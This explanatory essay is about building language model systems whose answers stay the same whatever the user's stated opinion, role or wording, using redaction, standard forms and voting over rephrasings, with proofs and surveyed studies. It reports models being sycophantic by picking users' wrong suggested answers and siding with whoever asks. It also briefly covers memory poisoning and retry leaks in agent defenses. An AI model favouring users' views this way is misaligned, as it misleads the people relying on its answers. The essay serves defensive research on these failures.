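# Making language model answers invariant by construction: redaction, standard forms and voting across rephrasings

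## Building invariance into a system instead of checking for it

A large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, takes in a text and generates a continuation, one word or piece of a word at a time. Any part of the text can influence the continuation, including details irrelevant to the question, such as an opinion the user mentions, a hint of who the user is, or the choice of phrasing. Developers usually respond by testing for such influence and training against it. Another approach leaves the model unchanged and adds processing steps around it that either keep the irrelevant details from reaching the model or largely cancel out their effects. This approach aims for invariance by construction, meaning that the answer stays the same because of how the system is built, whatever the model does.

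### One question asked several ways

Suppose a landlord asks a chatbot, "I think my tenant must pay for the broken boiler. Am I right?" Suppose also that local law makes the landlord pay for boiler repairs unless the tenant caused the damage, and nothing suggests the tenant did. The same question could have come with the opposite opinion, from the tenant, or in different words.

| Message | Who must pay? | "Am I right?" | What to do next |
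| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Landlord: "I think my tenant must pay for the broken boiler. Am I right?" | The landlord | No | Arrange the repair |
| Landlord: "I think I must pay for my tenant's broken boiler. Am I right?" | The landlord | Yes | Arrange the repair |
| Tenant: "I think my landlord must pay for the broken boiler. Am I right?" | The landlord | Yes | Report the fault in writing |
| Landlord: "Boiler's packed up at my rental. That's on the tenant, surely?" | The landlord | No | Arrange the repair |

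Liability depends on the law and the facts, which don't change from row to row, so the answer about liability should stay the same. The advice on what to do next should differ, because a landlord can send a plumber and a tenant usually has to ask for one.

The correct answer to "Am I right?" depends on the asker's opinion and role, even when the underlying judgment is the same, so a system that gave everyone the same yes or no would be wrong for someone. *Position* (Pres, Li and colleagues, 2026), which argues for training models on the relations between their answers, distinguishes invariance from equivariance. Invariance requires that a change *g* to the input *x* leave the output of the model *f* unchanged, so that f(g(x)) = f(x). Equivariance requires the output to change in a matching way, so that f(g(x)) = g′(f(x)), as when "no" becomes "yes" because the tenant is asking instead of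 the landlord. Restating the question as "Who must pay?" replaces the equivariance requirement with invariance, which is easier to meet.

An equivalence class is a set of inputs that should all receive the same answer. The four messages form an equivalence class for the question of who must pay. A system is invariant over the class if it gives them all the same answer or, since models usually sample their words with some randomness, the same distribution of answers. Someone has to decide which inputs belong in the class, and can get it wrong. For example, changing "the broken boiler" to "the boiler my tenant broke" adds a fact that could change who must pay, even though it looks like a light rewording.

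Sycophancy means favoring the user's stated view or side because it is the user's. Pres and colleagues treat it as a failure of invariance, in which two messages ask the same thing but reveal different preferences, and the model's answers differ in meaning. The two are not quite the same, because a model that contradicts every user breaks invariance without being sycophantic. Invariance removes one source of error but doesn't guarantee a correct answer. A model that tells every user the tenant must pay is perfectly invariant and, in this example, wrong.

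### How often models still fail

A user's stated opinion is enough to sway small models. In *When Truth Is Overridden*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) gave multiple-choice exam questions to seven models with roughly seven billion parameters each (parameters are the numbers that training adjusts). Before each question they put "I believe the right answer is…" and a wrong option. On average, the models picked that option 63.7% of the time, with a range from 46.6% to 95.1%. Some of those picks came from not knowing the answer, but random guessing among four options would pick it only 25% of the time. Whether the user claimed to be a beginner or a professor made little difference, but attributing the belief to other people ("They believe…") reduced the effect.

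Those models are small and now old. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) tested 102 models from 17 companies, including leading consumer models of September 2026 such as Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Its 60 opening messages covered 30 decisions, such as how much of $3 to send to a stranger, with one message for each of two opposite leanings. On average, every model gave more arguments for the user's leaning than against it, and the imbalance shows no significant trend since 2024. The test measures which arguments a model selects, so a model could favor each user's side and still reach the same verdict for both. Favoring the user's side also doesn't always do harm. In the accompanying experiment with about 1,500 people, talking to a measurably sycophantic chatbot narrowed the gap between participants who had started with opposite leanings by 0.22 standard deviations,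 apparently because the replies also carried useful information.

The closest match to the landlord and the tenant comes from Klem and Peters (2026), in *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models*. They took 1,000 quarrels from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong, and presented each quarrel twice, once from each side. The model had to either clear or blame the teller. DeepSeek-V4-Flash cleared both tellers in 82.3% of pairs through its programming interface and 43.0% through the consumer app. ChatGPT cleared both more often in the app, by 24.2 percentage points. These results can't all be read as side-taking, since a model that is lenient with everyone would also clear both tellers.

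The forced choice also didn't offer "neither of you" as an answer. Whatever its cause, the gap between app and interface is a reason for designers to be careful, because consumer apps can add hidden instructions and memories of earlier chats, which a guarantee about the message alone does not cover.

Much the same happens when only the addressee changes. In *Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses* (2026), seven models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, judged a post more agreeably or more vaguely when replying to its author than when evaluating it independently.

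*Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) points out that an answer flips only when the influence of the user's opinion outweighs the model's confidence in its own answer. A model with a lower flip rate than another may therefore be more confident while giving the user's opinion just as much weight. If a system hides the opinion from the model, the opinion has no influence, and the model's confidence no longer matters.

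The evidence on wording is more mixed. In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) paraphrased factual and mathematical questions, discarded paraphrases that failed automatic checks for sameness of meaning, and ran 13 models with the randomness switched off. Average accuracy typically moved by 5 points or less, but up to 23% of individual questions got a different grade after paraphrasing, and up to 47% of the paraphrase sets contained conflicting results. On grade-school math problems, for example, grading GPT-3.5's majority answer across wordings raised its score by only 1.5 points, yet that answer differed from its answer to the original wording on 12.7% of the problems. Some of the paraphrases were probably bad, since human annotators accepted between 92% and 98% of the pairs they checked, but a stricter filter did not change the conclusions. *The Wording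 Effect* (2026) also counts changes both from wrong to right and from right to wrong, and traces them to four kinds of rewording: word choice, the naming of people and things, tone, and sentence organization.

The newest of those 13 models date from 2025, and there are signs that later ones are steadier. Madur (2026), in *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?*, gave five models, including GPT-5.5 and Qwen3.5-397B, ten moral scenarios in two wordings each. Every model kept its verdict on nine or ten of them. The sample is very small, and a model that changes its verdict on one pair in five would still get a perfect score about one time in ten. Changing the nationality, age or other traits of the people in a scenario flipped at least one verdict in one to three of ten cases. *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) used 262 reworded prompts and found no reliable shift in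 how often four models put the protection of a subject first. But it compared overall rates, which can hold steady while individual answers flip, as Faghih and colleagues found, and the paper limits its conclusion to the rewrites it tested.

### Three designs

Each design places a base model, meaning the unmodified language model that produces the answers, inside a larger system.

Redaction removes or replaces chosen information, such as the user's opinion or identity, before the base model sees the input:

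When a landlord sends a message about a broken boiler, the system deletes the landlord's opinion and role from it. The base model then receives only "The boiler in a rented home is broken. Who must pay?" and answers "The landlord".

Canonicalization maps every message in the equivalence class to one standard form and passes on only that form:

The system uses any of the four messages to fill in a fixed form, which reads "Home: rented. Item: boiler. Fault: not working. Cause: unknown. Question: who pays?" The base model then receives the completed form and answers "The landlord".

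Paraphrase voting puts several rephrasings to the base model and returns the most common answer, or the most central one where answers are numbers or longer texts:

> landlord's message → write five rephrasings → base model answers each → landlord, landlord, tenant, landlord, landlord → "The landlord"

If redaction or canonicalization turns two messages into identical text, the base model receives the same input and cannot treat them differently, however sycophantic it is. The difficulty is then in this first step. If another language model deletes the text or fills in the form, it too may react to the landlord's opinion, for example by entering "Cause: tenant". Redaction is also prone to leakage, meaning that a reader can still infer a removed attribute from the remaining text. For example, "my rental" reveals that the writer is a landlord even after the word "landlord" is gone.

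Voting still lets the wording influence each answer, but relies on unusual answers being outnumbered. Voting alone does little about opinions, because if all five rephrasings keep "I think my tenant must pay", the opinion influences every vote. A related method, randomized smoothing, returns the model's most likely answer under random changes to the input, which can yield a provable range of changes within which the answer stays the same.

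None of the three can tell the landlord what to do next unless the role comes back in at a later stage.

### Verifying or training the model instead

Formal verification tries to prove that a finished model already gives the same answer throughout the class. For a short list of messages, this only requires running the model on each one. For all texts up to some length, it is infeasible. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) explains that the number of texts grows exponentially with length, and a verifier that can only query the model may have to try every one. With a vocabulary of 50,000 word pieces, there are about 10⁹⁴ texts of 20 pieces. Tools that analyze a network's internals avoid this enumeration, but only at small scale. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports on the yearly contest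 between such tools, where the largest network was an image classifier with 138 million parameters. Qwen3.5-397B has nearly 3,000 times as many. The contest's sentence-classification task used networks with about 4,000 parameters and 30 input numbers. A separate language model turns each sentence into numbers, and the tools try to prove that the small network gives one label everywhere in the smallest box around a sentence's known paraphrases. Other paraphrases can fall outside the box, where the proof does not apply. The contest did adopt a new specification format that can describe several runs of the same network, which is needed to state invariance.

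Consistency training changes the model itself. In *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025) recorded a model's answers to clean questions, then trained it to give the same answers when the user also stated a preference for a wrong option. A variant trains the model's internal activations to match instead of its words. Google's Gemma 3 27B avoided the user's wrong suggestion on 67.8% of exam questions before training and about 80% after training with either variant. Gemini 2.5 Flash rose from 86.0% to 89.2% with the word-based variant and barely changed with the activation-based one. Accuracy on unmodified questions changed little. Gemma still chose the suggested answer about one time in five, and a good score on tested phrasings does not prove that the model will resist new ones. The method also copies any mistakes in the clean answers,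 and Pres and colleagues cite an experiment in which consistency training amplified sycophancy in models built for the purpose.

### Four kinds of assurance

Suppose the landlord and the tenant each fill in a web form with drop-down menus for the item, the fault and the cause, and no free text. If they choose the same entries and the software passes nothing else along, the base model receives the same input and the distribution of answers is exactly the same. This holds for every model, and no experiment is needed to confirm it.

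Other systems come with a certificate, which is a proof, under stated assumptions, that an answer will not change over a specified set of inputs. For example, a certificate for a smoothed system might guarantee that the answer will stay "the landlord" as long as no more than three words of the message change. The guarantee does not cover a message with four changed words. Some proofs allow the probabilities of the answers to shift slightly and limit how far they can shift.

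Assurance can also depend on an untested assumption. "If the redaction step removes every trace of the user's role, the answer cannot depend on the role" is a valid argument, but its conclusion is only assured if the redaction is complete. A system that leaves redaction to a language model starts with this conditional assurance, and gains a stronger kind only if someone finds a way to guarantee complete redaction.

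The remaining kind of assurance rests only on measurement. For example, someone sends 1,000 pairs of messages through the system and finds that the liability answer changed in 12. They can estimate from this how often the answer would change for similar messages, but they have little evidence about unusual messages or about a user who keeps rephrasing to get the answer they want. Consistency training and paraphrase voting without a proved bound both give this kind of assurance.

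One system can combine several kinds of assurance. The boiler service might have exact assurance for the user's account name, which its software never passes to the model. It might have conditional assurance for the role and only a measured rate for the wording.

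## What can be proved when information is removed or inputs are standardized

Redaction and canonicalization both work in two steps. A first step c turns the user's message x into a text c(x), and the base model g then answers that text, so the whole system is F(x) = g(c(x)). For the landlord's message, c(x) might be "The boiler in a rented home is broken. Who must pay?", and F(x) is g's reply to that text.

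### The guarantee comes from the first step alone

If c is deterministic, then for any two messages x and x′, F(x) = F(x′) holds for every base model g exactly when c(x) = c(x′).

If c(x) and c(x′) are identical, g gives the same answer to both, so F(x) = F(x′). If they differ, even by a comma, one possible base model answers "The landlord" to c(x) and "The tenant" to every other text. With this model, F(x) and F(x′) differ, so no guarantee can cover all models.

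That second model is contrived, and a real one would probably ignore the comma. But then invariance depends on how one particular model behaves, and someone has to test it again after every update. Some differences are also harder to ignore than a comma. If a redaction step replaces each opinion with "[opinion removed]", the marker appears only when the user gave an opinion, so the base model can still respond to the fact that the user had one.

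The first half of the proof uses no property of g, so the guarantee still holds if the operator replaces the model. The two messages get the same answer even from a model trained to flatter landlords, provided that c stays the same, g receives nothing else that differs between the two messages, and g's random draws are independent of the messages.

Image recognition has used this design for some time. *Equivariance with Learned Canonicalization Functions* (2023) trains a small network to bring an image into a standard position before an ordinary classifier processes it. *Improved Canonicalization for Model Agnostic Equivariance* (2024) restates the guarantee, which holds for any classifier if the first step tracks the rotation correctly. *Test-Time Canonicalization by Foundation Models for Robust Perception* (2025) warns that the standard version may look unlike anything in the classifier's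 training data, which lowers accuracy. A base model trained mostly on ordinary questions could likewise be less accurate on a terse form.

For tasks such as outlining an object, the image systems also rotate the result back to match the original picture. The boiler service can do something similar when the landlord asks "Am I right?". Ordinary code outside the base model stores the landlord's claim that the tenant must pay, compares it with the verdict "The landlord", and prints "No". The claim then affects the yes or no, as it should, but not the verdict.

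Every invariant system can be written with this structure, provided c merges only the messages it has to. *Probabilistic symmetries and invariant neural networks* (2019) proves this for equivalence classes generated by symmetries such as rotations. It uses a function that has one value on each class and different values on different classes, and shows that an answer distribution is invariant exactly when the answer can be produced from that value and independent randomness. If c merges too much, for example through a form with no "Cause" field, no base model can recover the distinction, and some answers will be wrong for one of the merged cases.

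### When the first step is random

If a language model performs the redaction, it may redact the same message differently on different runs. Then c(x) is a distribution over texts, and the guarantee becomes a limit on how far the answers can shift. The limit uses the total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities of the same event under two distributions. For distributions p and q over texts t, it equals ½ Σ |p(t) − q(t)|.

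Suppose a language model fills in the boiler form, and its "Cause" entry depends slightly on who is writing:

| Entry on the form | Landlord's message | Tenant's message | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cause: unknown | 90% | 94% | 4 points |
| Cause: tenant | 8% | 1% | 7 points |
| Cause: wear | 2% | 5% | 3 points |

The differences add up to 14 percentage points, and the distance is half of that, or 0.07. For any base model, the probability of a given answer therefore differs between the two users by at most 7 percentage points.

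To see why, let g(A|t) be the probability that the base model's answer to text t falls in some set A, such as all answers that blame the tenant. The two users' probabilities of getting an answer in A differ by Σ (p(t) − q(t)) g(A|t). Since g(A|t) lies between 0 and 1, the sum is largest when g(A|t) is 1 wherever p(t) exceeds q(t) and 0 elsewhere. It then equals the total of the positive differences, which is the total variation distance. This is a case of the data-processing inequality, by which applying the same step, random or not, to two distributions cannot move them further apart. *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations* (2019) states the inequality for a whole family of distances.

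A model that gives the answer "the tenant" exactly when the form contains "Cause: tenant" reaches the limit. It gives that answer to the landlord 8% of the time and to the tenant 1% of the time, a gap of 7 points. A more realistic model might answer "the tenant" 5% of the time when the cause is unknown, 90% when the form lists the tenant as the cause and 2% when it lists wear. It would then give that answer to the landlord 11.7% of the time and to the tenant 5.7% of the time, a gap of 6 points.

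The limit applies to a single answer, so even a small limit is weak protection against someone who keeps asking. If both users submit their message ten times and the runs are independent, the landlord has a 57% chance of getting at least one form that blames the tenant, compared with 10% for the tenant.

An engineer also has to estimate the distance. With three possible entries, this can be done by running the form-filler a few thousand times on each message, though the estimate has sampling error and holds only for those two messages. With free text, almost every run may produce new wording, so the distance can be close to 1 even if all the versions mean the same thing.

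*FARE* (2022), a precedent from fairness research, transforms data about people and certifies a limit on how differently any classifier trained on the result can treat two groups. It uses the fact that the best possible guesser of a person's group, with both groups weighted equally, is right with probability ½ + ½d, where d is the total variation distance between the two groups' distributions of transformed data. For d = 0.07, that is 53.5%. The formula applies only to the best possible guesser, so a leakage experiment in which one guesser fails to recover the removed attribute doesn't prove that a better one would also fail.

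### The precedent in computer security

Security researchers have worked on nearly the same problem since the 1980s, though with secrets rather than opinions. *Security Policies and Security Models* (Goguen and Meseguer, 1982) describes a computer as a machine that receives commands from users and shows each user some output. One group of users is noninterfering with another if, for every possible history of commands, deleting all of the first group's commands doesn't change what the second group sees. Redaction achieves this by not passing certain inputs to the system, which then behaves as if they had never been sent.

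Goguen and Meseguer say that their approach does not cover forbidden information that someone infers from permitted information. Leakage is the corresponding problem in redaction. If a phrase such as "my rental" survives redaction, the landlord's and the tenant's texts still differ, so the factorization result does not guarantee the same answer for both.

Checking whether a program is noninterfering is impossible in general. According to *Transparent IFC Enforcement* (2020), a paper on information-flow control (IFC), neither analyzing the code nor monitoring its execution can detect violations precisely. The alternative is to change how the program runs so that violations cannot happen. Devriese and Piessens introduced such a method in *Noninterference Through Secure Multi-Execution* (2010).

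A script on a webmail page can leak a user's e-mail by putting its text into the address of an image, which sends the text to the outside server that hosts the image. Secure multi-execution prevents this by running the script twice. The public run receives the default value "undefined" instead of the e-mail, and only this run may contact the outside server. The confidential run receives the real e-mail, but the browser ignores its requests to that server. The server therefore gets only the word "undefined". This works for any script, even a malicious one, because the run that produces the public output never receives the secret. A harmless script behaves as before, as long as it finishes. On a dual-core computer, running the two copies one after the other at least doubled the time on most benchmarks. Running them in parallel added 2% to 25% to the time and 50% to 100% to memory use.

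The boiler service could use the same arrangement to give practical advice. One run of the base model receives only the redacted question and produces the verdict. A second run receives the full message and the verdict, and writes the next steps. The guarantee covers only the verdict, so the advice can still be sycophantic, for example by adding that the landlord has a strong case against the tenant anyway.

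Devriese and Piessens proved their result for programs without randomness and offered only an intuition for the random case. In *The LLMbda Calculus*, Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) supply a proof for systems built around language models. They define a small programming language for AI agents, programs in which a model calls tools and acts on the results. Every value carries a label such as "secret" or "untrusted", and anything computed from it inherits the label. Their theorem covers every program in the language and any probability distribution over the model's replies, and they verified it with the proof checker Lean.

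The theorem's one gap is that a secret may influence whether the program finishes. The distance between the visible results is then at most the average of the probabilities of not finishing under the two secrets. If a run fails to finish 2% of the time with one secret and 6% with the other, the distance is at most 0.04. A chatbot that times out more often for landlords than for tenants would have this kind of leak.

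### Paths around the first step

Everything above assumes that the base model receives only c(x). A deployed chatbot usually also gives the model earlier turns of the conversation, stored memories, retrieved documents and tool results. The factorization result then applies to the combined input, and the guarantee fails if any part of that input differs.

If the landlord opens with "I own a flat in Leeds" and asks about the boiler two messages later, redacting only the latest message leaves the role visible in the first. Garby and colleagues handle this by giving the whole conversation a label, so a reply counts as secret once a secret has entered the history. A program can also clear the conversation or work in a temporary copy of it. In one example, a program tells the model to remember that x is false, corrects this to true only if a secret is true, and then asks for x. The system stops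 the program before the correction reaches the model.

Memory works the same way over a longer period. *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (2026) notes that persistent memory can carry an attacker's content from one session to the next. An ordinary saved note such as "owns two flats" can carry over in the same way. *SPA* (2026), a paper on agents that persist across queries, describes the existing system FIDES, which labels the model's context by combining the labels of everything the model has seen. A single sensitive detail in memory then makes the entire context sensitive.

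The model receives retrieved documents and the user's question as one sequence of text. *AgentSecBench* (2026) points out that an application can describe which parts are trusted, but the model's next word still depends on all of them. In the boiler service, the user's opinion could affect the answer even if no document states it. If the search engine receives the original message, "my tenant must pay" may bring up pages written for landlords, so the search has to use the redacted text too. A tool that looks up the user's account and returns "Customer type: landlord" can also bypass the redaction.

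Leaks through retries are easier to overlook. Garby and colleagues found one in CaMeL, a leading defense for agents. CaMeL tracks secrets during each run, but an ordinary loop outside the tracked part restarts the run after a failure. Whether the security policy blocked a run reveals one bit about the secret, so unlimited restarts can reveal all of it, one bit at a time. A "try again" button under the boiler verdict poses a similar problem, because users decide when to stop based on the answer they hoped for.

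Designers sometimes deliberately let a limited amount of untrusted information through. Garby and colleagues let an agent treat a label derived from an untrusted e-mail as trusted if it comes from a short fixed list, since a choice among n options carries at most log₂ n bits. A "Cause" field with four options therefore passes on at most two bits. This keeps out flattery and long arguments, but a single bit is enough to reverse the verdict on the boiler.

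Closing every path can also make a system less useful. Garby and colleagues tested agents on 16 simulated banking tasks, running each task three times. With GPT-5.2 as the model and no attacks, CaMeL completed 66.7% of the runs with its policy checks off and 37.5% with them on. Their own agent completed 75% with enforcement always on, partly because it can declare some untrusted data trusted when it plans a task. With so few tasks, these percentages are uncertain by around 20 points either way.

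### Small rewordings add up to a different question

The proofs take the equivalence classes as given. This is harmless for rotated photographs, because two rotations in a row are again a rotation, but it is a problem for paraphrases. In *What Is a Paraphrase?*, Bhagat and Hovy distinguish the strict sameness of meaning required in logic from the approximate sameness that linguists accept and find hard to define. Strict sameness is transitive, meaning that if A means the same as B and B the same as C, then A means the same as C. Approximate sameness is not transitive, as a short chain shows. Each line is a possible start to a message that ends "Who must pay?"

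1. The boiler broke during the tenancy.
2. The boiler broke while the tenant was using it.
3. The boiler broke as the tenant was using it.
4. The boiler broke because of how the tenant was using it.
5. The tenant's use of the boiler broke it.
6. The tenant broke the boiler.

Most people would accept each line as a light rewording of the one before, partly because "as" can mean "while" or "because". But under the rule that landlords pay unless the tenant caused the damage, the correct answer is "the landlord" for line 1 and "the tenant" for line 6. A system that gives the same answer to both lines in every neighboring pair has F(1) = F(2), F(2) = F(3) and so on, so F(1) = F(6) and it must get line 1 or line 6 wrong.

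Such chains occur in real data. Chen, Ji and Evans (2020), in *Finding Friends and Flipping Frenemies*, examined about 404,000 pairs of Quora questions that annotators had labeled as duplicates or not. They found 90 pairs labeled "not duplicate" that were still connected by a chain of "duplicate" labels. Some of the "not duplicate" labels were plain mistakes, such as the one on two questions that differ only in "color" and "colour". Other pairs really are different questions, such as whether hamsters can eat carrot and whether they can eat honey, or when people usually get married and why they do.

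Chen and colleagues assumed that being a paraphrase is transitive, so they treated all 90 conflicting pairs as errors and relabeled them as duplicates. There may be more conflicts, because their method detects one only where annotators labeled every link in a chain and also the pair at its ends. They used the same assumption to add over 114,000 duplicate pairs that nobody had checked. A canonicalization step built from these labels would map the carrot and honey questions to the same standard form, so the base model would have to give both the same answer.

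A similar argument applies to classifiers of numerical data. Leino, Wang and Fredrikson (2021), in *Globally-Robust Neural Networks*, call a classifier locally robust at a point if it gives the same label to everything within a distance ε of that point. They observe that this cannot hold at every point unless the classifier is degenerate, and *The Pros and Cons of Adversarial Robustness* (2023) states the result for every ε, however small. This is because two inputs with different labels can be connected by a series of steps shorter than ε, and if no step changed the label, both inputs would have the same label. Text doesn't vary continuously, so the result does not carry over automatically. It applies wherever a chain of small rewordings exists, as in the boiler example, but not to the options of a drop-down menu, which have no such chain between them.

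Any c creates sharp boundaries between messages, because two messages either produce the same text or they don't. The designer can choose where the boundaries go but cannot avoid them. In image recognition, *Adaptive Canonicalization with Application to Invariant Anisotropic Geometric Networks* (2025) notes that a small change to the input may abruptly switch which standard view an earlier method selects. In the boiler chain, the form might contain "Cause: unknown" up to line 3 and "Cause: tenant" from line 4.

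Leino and colleagues relax the requirement by letting the classifier abstain. It must never give different labels to two inputs within ε of each other, but it can label one and abstain on the other. Their networks learn to abstain in a band between the classes. The boiler service could do this by answering lines 3 and 4 with "It depends on whether the tenant caused the fault". Neighboring messages would then never get contradictory verdicts, and the messages at both ends of the list would get the right ones. The service would lose strict invariance, since a light rewording could turn a verdict into a request for more information.

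### When a language model writes the standard form

Even with well-chosen classes, c must map every message in a class to the same text. Ordinary code can do this for menu choices. For free text, the obvious tool is another language model with an instruction such as "restate the question neutrally", but it is not guaranteed to produce identical text for equivalent messages. It may write "Who pays for boiler repairs in a rented home?" for the landlord and "Is the landlord responsible for a faulty boiler?" for the tenant. Switching off the model's randomness does not fix this, because it only makes the output the same when the input is the same, and the landlord and tenant send different messages.

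If c restates a message x without changing its meaning, c(x) belongs to the same class as x. A correct c must map both to the same standard form, so c(c(x)) = c(x). This necessary condition is easy to test by checking that applying c a second time changes nothing.

Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models*, ran something close to this test. They had models paraphrase a sentence, then paraphrase the result, for 15 rounds. The texts tended to alternate between two wordings rather than settle on one, so each version resembled the one from two rounds earlier. In one example with GPT-4o-mini, rounds 7 and 9 describe the filibuster in the US Senate as a "safeguard" in almost identical sentences, while round 8 calls it a "protection". Average similarity to the version two rounds back, where 1 is an exact match, was 0.60 for Llama 3 70B, 0.81 for GPT-4o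 and 0.86 for Qwen2.5-7B.

Some alternation is expected when a model is told to paraphrase, because paraphrasing means changing the wording. But the pattern also appeared when the prompt asked for polishing (0.86) or clarification (0.83), which are closer to canonicalization. It persisted when the researchers switched prompts or models from round to round. The models tested are from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones may be steadier. Even a model that passed the test could still rewrite the landlord's and the tenant's messages as two different stable texts.

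A safer arrangement limits the language model to choosing among fixed entries and lets ordinary code assemble the text. The user's opinion can still influence the choice, but because there are only a few possible outputs, an engineer can estimate how often this happens and use the total variation bound to put an upper limit on the effect on the answer. Robust encodings replace the language model with a fixed table, which makes the first step repeatable but restricts the rewordings it can handle.

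## What can be proved when answers are averaged or put to a vote

The guarantees for redaction and canonicalization hold only if equivalent messages end up as identical or nearly identical text. A guarantee for voting requires only that the versions drawn from two equivalent messages overlap enough, so proving it requires measuring that overlap.

### Asking every version

Sometimes the overlap is complete. Suppose the boiler service shows the base model one statement from each side and calls the two people Person A and Person B. The landlord's app puts the landlord first, as Person A, and the tenant's app does the same for the tenant. The model answers "A" or "B", and ordinary code translates the letter back into "the landlord" or "the tenant". An imaginary model that favors whoever speaks first might respond like this:

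| Who speaks first | Who is Person A | Chance of the verdict "the landlord" |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Landlord | Landlord | 40% |
| Landlord | Tenant | 50% |
| Tenant | Landlord | 80% |
| Tenant | Tenant | 90% |

A single query would return an answer blaming the landlord 40% of the time in the landlord's app and 90% of the time in the tenant's app. If the service queries the model with all four versions and averages the probabilities, the figure is 65% in both apps.

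This works because swapping the order or the labels in any of the four versions produces another of the four. The averaged answer is F(x) = (1/|G|) Σ f(gx), where G contains every combination of swaps (including no swap) and f(gx) is the translated answer to version gx. Starting from a different version only changes the order of the terms in the sum, so the average is exactly invariant for any base model.

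Leaving out some versions can break the guarantee. If the service swaps only the labels, the landlord's app averages the first two rows and gets 45%, while the tenant's app averages the last two and gets 85%. The rule for combining answers must also not depend on which version the user sent. For example, a majority vote over four answers can end in a tie. If the service then returned the answer to the user's own version, the landlord and tenant could again get different answers. Returning a fixed reply such as "undecided" would avoid this.

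The service can instead pick one of the four versions at random, with equal chances, and ask the model only that one. The chance that the answer is "the landlord" is then 65% for both users, so the distribution of answers is exactly invariant, and this takes only one query. But the same user may get a different verdict on the next try.

Averaging over every possible order takes many queries when there are many items to reorder. Four options have 24 possible orders, and ten have about 3.6 million. If the designer only wants invariance to rotating the list, ten queries are enough for ten options. Averaging also doesn't remove an error that all the versions share.

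### A vote over random rephrasings

A free-text message has too many rephrasings to list, but a system can draw some at random. Let pₐ(x) be the probability that the base model gives answer *a* to a random rephrasing of message x. The ideal vote returns the answer with the highest pₐ(x), as a vote over infinitely many random rephrasings would.

Now take an equivalent message x′, and suppose the distributions of rephrasings for x and x′ are within total variation distance δ. By the bound used earlier for a random first step, no answer's probability differs by more than δ between the two messages. The winner can therefore lose at most δ and any rival can gain at most δ:

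pₐ(x′) − p_b(x′) ≥ (pₐ(x) − δ) − (p_b(x) + δ) = pₐ(x) − p_b(x) − 2δ

If the winner leads by more than 2δ at x, it also wins at x′. With only two possible answers, a lead that large is a share above ½ + δ. For δ = 0.2, the guarantee applies to "the landlord" if it gets more than 70% of the ideal vote at x.

A real system collects only a sample of votes, so it needs a lower bound on the true share. The usual choice is the one-sided 95% Clopper–Pearson bound, which is the true share at which an answer would get at least this many votes 5% of the time. If 85 of 100 votes go to "the landlord", the bound is 77.9%, which is above 70%, so the answer is certified. If 17 of 20 votes do, the sample share is still 85%, but the bound is 65.6%, so the answer is not certified.

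| Votes for the winner | Lower bound on its true share | Largest δ covered |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 4 of 5 | 34.3% | None |
| 5 of 5 | 54.9% | 0.049 |
| 17 of 20 | 65.6% | 0.156 |
| 18 of 20 | 71.7% | 0.217 |
| 85 of 100 | 77.9% | 0.278 |
| 850 of 1,000 | 83.0% | 0.330 |

Five votes are thus nearly useless for certification, even if they all agree. For δ = 0.2, certification requires at least nine votes, and nine are enough only if they are unanimous.

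The calculation assumes independent draws. If a language model writes five rephrasings in a single reply, it probably makes them differ on purpose, so they aren't independent and the bound no longer applies. A careful system also uses one batch of votes to pick the likely winner and a fresh batch to measure its share, because the votes that picked the winner slightly overstate its share. Even then, the 95% refers to the procedure, which may wrongly certify up to one message in twenty.

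The certificate covers only the ideal vote, so a finite vote can still give a different answer. In the example with 85 of 100 votes, the landlord's share for the tenant's message could be as low as 57.9%. At that share, a vote over five rephrasings would return "the tenant" about 35% of the time, and a vote over 101 about 5%. Abstaining when the vote is close, as Leino and colleagues' classifiers do near a decision boundary, reduces the risk of contradictory verdicts.

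### Choosing changes whose overlap is known

All of this needs a value for δ. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) shows how to get one for images by adding random noise from a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution to every pixel, instead of asking a model for variants. If two images are a distance r apart and the noise has standard deviation σ, the shape of the noise alone implies that the two distributions of noisy images have total variation distance 2Φ(r/2σ) − 1, where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution.

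Seferis, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models*, restate the resulting certificate. If the winning label has probability p > ½ under the noise, it stays the winner for every image within distance σΦ⁻¹(p). This radius is larger than the one from the 2δ rule, at 0.84σ rather than 0.77σ for p = 0.8, and 2.33σ rather than 1.32σ for p = 0.99. The rule assumes that the winner could lose the full δ. But when the winner already holds 99%, the noise produces a different label only 1% of the time, and a slight shift of Gaussian noise raises that probability by less than δ.

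The number of samples also limits the radius. With 95% confidence, 100 unanimous votes certify a radius of 1.9σ and 100,000 certify 4.0σ, so using a thousand times as many samples roughly doubles the radius. Seferis and colleagues say that 10,000 to 100,000 samples are usually required, but argue that a hundredth or a thousandth as many can be used with little loss.

A system can't add small amounts of numerical noise to words, so text needs another source of randomness. In SAFER (2020), Ye, Gong and Liu replace words with random draws from fixed lists of synonyms. Suppose the lists for "boiler" and "heater" have five equally likely entries each and share four of them. Changing "boiler" to "heater" then shifts the distribution by exactly δ = 0.2, because one of the five entries in each list is missing from the other. If a second word with the same overlap also changes, δ rises to 1 − 0.8²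 = 0.36. The winner then needs more than 86% of the ideal vote, so 85 votes out of 100 no longer suffice. If two words have the same list, δ is 0 and the invariance is exact.

We can't calculate δ this way when a language model paraphrases freely. As with a first step that writes free text, an engineer could at best estimate δ for one pair of messages, and the estimate might be close to 1. Counting paraphrases with the same meaning as identical would lower δ, but the proof would then have to assume that the base model treats them identically, which is what the designer wanted to guarantee. Any assurance about such a vote therefore has to come from measurement rather than proof.

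### Certificates for edited text

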